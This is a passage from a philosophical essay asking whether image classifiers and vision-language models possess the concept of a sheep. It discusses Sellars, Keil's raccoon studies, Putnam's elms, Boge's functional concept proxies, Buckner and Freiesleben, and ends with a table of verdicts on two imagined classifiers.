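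An image classifier would still fall short of Camp's second requirement, because it activates its "sheep" features only when someone gives it an image. Vision-language models do better, because they can discuss sheep without a picture, combine "sheep" with "sofa" and draw conclusions from "that's a sheep" in text. If those conclusions count as real inferences, such a model could meet Brandom's standard for the word "sheep" and still be poor at observing sheep. On Sellars's account, observing a sheep requires both responding reliably to sheep and understanding what follows from reporting one. GPT-5's errors with unexpected objects are failures to respond reliably. The blind shepherd can no longer respond to sheep by sight either, but still has the concept.

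### When a sheep looks like a goat

Knowing what follows from "sheep" includes knowing which changes an animal can undergo and still be a sheep. In studies that the psychologist Frank Keil published in the 1980s, children heard about a raccoon that doctors had made to look like a skunk by dyeing its fur and giving it a white stripe down its back. The youngest children tended to say that it was now a skunk. Older ones, by the age of about nine or ten, mostly said it was still a raccoon. But when the story was about a coffee pot that someone had made into a bird feeder, even the older children accepted that it was now a bird feeder.

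The older children seemed to believe that an animal is a raccoon because of something other than its appearance, even if they couldn't have said what. Artifacts such as coffee pots have no such hidden nature, which is consistent with the relative success of programs that recognise chairs by function.

Keil's raccoon also shows that a classifier can be flawless only if we leave out certain cases. Suppose a vet alters a sheep until it looks exactly like a particular goat, and someone photographs both animals in the same pose. The two photographs could be identical, but the correct labels would differ, so no program given only the photograph can get both right. A person who saw only the photographs would also be wrong about one of them, but she would change her mind if told about the vet, which is information the classifier has no way to receive.

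If having the concept requires this kind of knowledge, neither classifier has the concept. But by that standard, Keil's youngest children may not have had the concept of a raccoon either, although they used the word and understood the story. It seems more natural to say they had the concept and were wrong about raccoons.

In the 1970s, Hilary Putnam said that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but that he still meant elms when he said "elm", because other people could tell the difference and he used the word as they did. What a word refers to therefore depends partly on experts and partly on what the things around us are like. Tyler Burge made a similar point with the example of a patient who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. The patient is mistaken, since arthritis affects only joints, but to be mistaken about arthritis he must be thinking about arthritis.

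This position gives the least support to sorting as a test of concepts, since Putnam had the concept of an elm but couldn't pick one out. On this view, machines that are bad at recognising things might therefore still have concepts. Some philosophers have argued that a chatbot could share our concepts through our language even if it has never perceived anything. Their example is a medical chatbot that has to find out whether a patient has a rash. Its job concerns rashes and not just the word "rash", it relies on what patients tell it, and it would correct its use of a word if people said it was wrong. By the same argument, a model that only predicts the next word has no job that concerns rashes, so it doesn't represent them.

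An image classifier's job concerns things outside language, but the classifier can't take part in the practice that links a speaker's words to the experts'. Putnam was ready to accept correction about elms, which a classifier with fixed weights can't do. Deferring to experts seems to require treating other people's use of a word as the standard for one's own, and a classifier has no use of the word apart from its scores. One could reply that it accepted correction throughout its training, when each label changed its weights, but by that standard a thermostat would defer to the engineer who calibrates it.

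A vision-language model can at least accept a correction during a conversation. If someone tells it that the goat-like animal in the picture is a hair sheep, it can use that fact in its next answer. Its errors about sheep in kitchens might then be like the patient's error about arthritis, which was a mistake by someone who had the concept. On this view, having a concept requires little knowledge. Putnam could mean elms while knowing almost nothing about them, so even if a model shares our concept of a sheep, we can infer little about how much it has learned about sheep, and even less about how well it can find one.

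### Doing a concept's job

Boge avoids a yes-or-no verdict by using what he calls functional concept proxies. Something inside a network is a proxy for a concept if it has the same effects as the concept would in a certain set of tasks, but not in some other task.

On this definition, both imaginary classifiers can have proxies for the concept of a sheep, but the proxies differ in how many tasks they can handle. The grass-bound classifier's proxy works for photographs in which grass goes with sheep and fails for photographs taken in kitchens. The flawless classifier's proxy works for ordinary photographs but can't be used to predict which way the flock will run. Boge accepts that even an automatic door presumably has a proxy for "person", but he thinks deep networks are special because they develop proxies that nobody built into them.

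Part of his evidence comes from a study by David Bau and colleagues of a network that generates pictures. They found units that were active where the network drew trees. The more of these units they switched off, the fewer trees appeared, so the units did part of what the concept of a tree does for someone drawing a wood. Other units produced greyish-violet smudges in pictures of bedrooms, and switching those off improved the pictures.

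Boge argues that the smudges suggest the network lacks concepts. If it treats a meaningless smudge as part of a bedroom in the same way as a bed, it has probably learned which patterns of pixels go together rather than what beds are. This argument is less convincing than his others, because the smudges may be faults in how the network draws and not in what it has learned about bedrooms, just as a painter whose brush drips doesn't believe that bedrooms contain drips.

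A better argument is that people can keep enriching a concept by connecting it to others. A biology student may start a course knowing only that epigenetics sounds like genetics, and by the end connect it with diabetes and antibiotics. Boge doubts that a network with a fixed design, trained to minimise one loss, can do this. A classifier can't learn that sheep get foot rot. But Boge also expected that systems with several kinds of input would make it easier to defend attributing concepts to networks. Vision-language models are such systems, and they can connect sheep with foot rot in text, although the ORIC results suggested that they don't always use such knowledge when judging pictures.

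The boundary between a proxy and a poor concept is also unclear. Keil's youngest children could use "raccoon" correctly for ordinary raccoons but not for the altered one, so by Boge's definition they might have had only a proxy. Boge could reply that their idea of a raccoon was open to revision, since older children judge the altered animal differently. That would make the ability to learn more about sheep as important as anything a system has already learned about them.

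Cameron Buckner is more willing than Brandom to credit networks with something like concepts. He defends a version of empiricism, the view that general ideas come from experience, and argues that convolutional networks (the family that includes ResNet-50) show how this could work. Layer by layer, they transform an image so that differences that don't matter to the category, such as an animal's position, have less and less effect. Buckner calls this transformational abstraction. On this account, the flawless classifier does a large part of what empiricists meant by forming a general idea, because it ignores pose, lighting and scenery while keeping what sheep have in common.

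A classifier that recognises sheep only on grass also abstracts, but it discards the animals and keeps the scenery. Abstraction removes whatever doesn't help predict the label, so what remains depends on the training photographs. Buckner's account can explain how a network might learn a general idea of a sheep, but it doesn't guarantee that the network will. Freiesleben notes that Buckner does not claim networks' abstractions are the same as human concepts.

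Freiesleben finds mixed evidence on that point in his own survey. He distinguishes features that define a class, features that people use as likely signs of it, equally reliable features that people don't use, and accidents of the dataset. For sweaters, these might be, respectively, the shape, the pleats, a fine texture in the image and the backdrop's colour. Sheep fit the scheme less neatly, because Keil's older children would say that no visible feature defines an animal.

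Freiesleben notes that developers can adapt a trained network to a new task with few new examples. He takes this as evidence that networks learn human concepts, because adapting a network would be hard if it had learned only accidental features. His evidence against this view is that networks can be misled by changes to a picture that are too small for people to see. In one well-known example, such a change made a network label a panda as a gibbon, though it had recognised the panda before. He follows earlier researchers in concluding that networks learn both human and non-human concepts, and suspects that the useful non-human concepts outnumber the human ones.

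The flawless classifier might therefore recognise every sheep by a texture that no person has ever noticed. On the sorting view, it would still have the concept of a sheep. But it might not share *our* concept, and it could fail on images from a new kind of camera that didn't capture the texture.

Freiesleben is more sceptical that single units store concepts. He thinks a unit does so only if it is active when the thing is present and affects the network's answers in the way the concept should. Network dissection counted a unit as a match if the region that excited it and the labelled region overlapped by as little as 4% of their combined area, and even the best examples reached only about 30%. In one network, up to 37 units matched "airplane". A follow-up study found that removing units typically reduced accuracy on the affected class by about 8%, although one class lost 50%. These results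 count against a single "sheep unit", but a network could still spread its representation of sheep over many units, as the success of last-layer retraining with birds suggests.

### Verdicts on the two classifiers

Most of these positions distinguish less sharply between the two classifiers than one might expect. A classifier's reliance on grass matters a great deal if having the concept of a sheep means sorting sheep correctly, but hardly at all if it means reasoning about sheep or knowing that they have a hidden nature.

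| What having the concept depends on | Grass-bound classifier | Flawless classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting the clear cases | Lacks the concept | Has it, or one that picks out the same photographs |
| What causes the state | State means "grass", so "sheep" for an empty pasture is no mistake | State means "sheep" or "thing that looks like a sheep" |
| What the state is for | Answer means "sheep" if labels or users fix its function, so the empty pasture is a mistake | Answer means "sheep" on the same condition |
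| Making inferences | Lacks the concept | Lacks the concept |
| Knowing that looks don't make a sheep | Lacks the concept | Lacks the concept |
| Deferring to experts | Lacks the concept, unless training counts as deferring | Same verdict |
| Doing the concept's job in some tasks | Has a proxy that works where grass goes with sheep | Has a proxy that works for ordinary photographs |
| Abstracting from experience | Has abstracted the scenery | Has a general idea of how sheep look |
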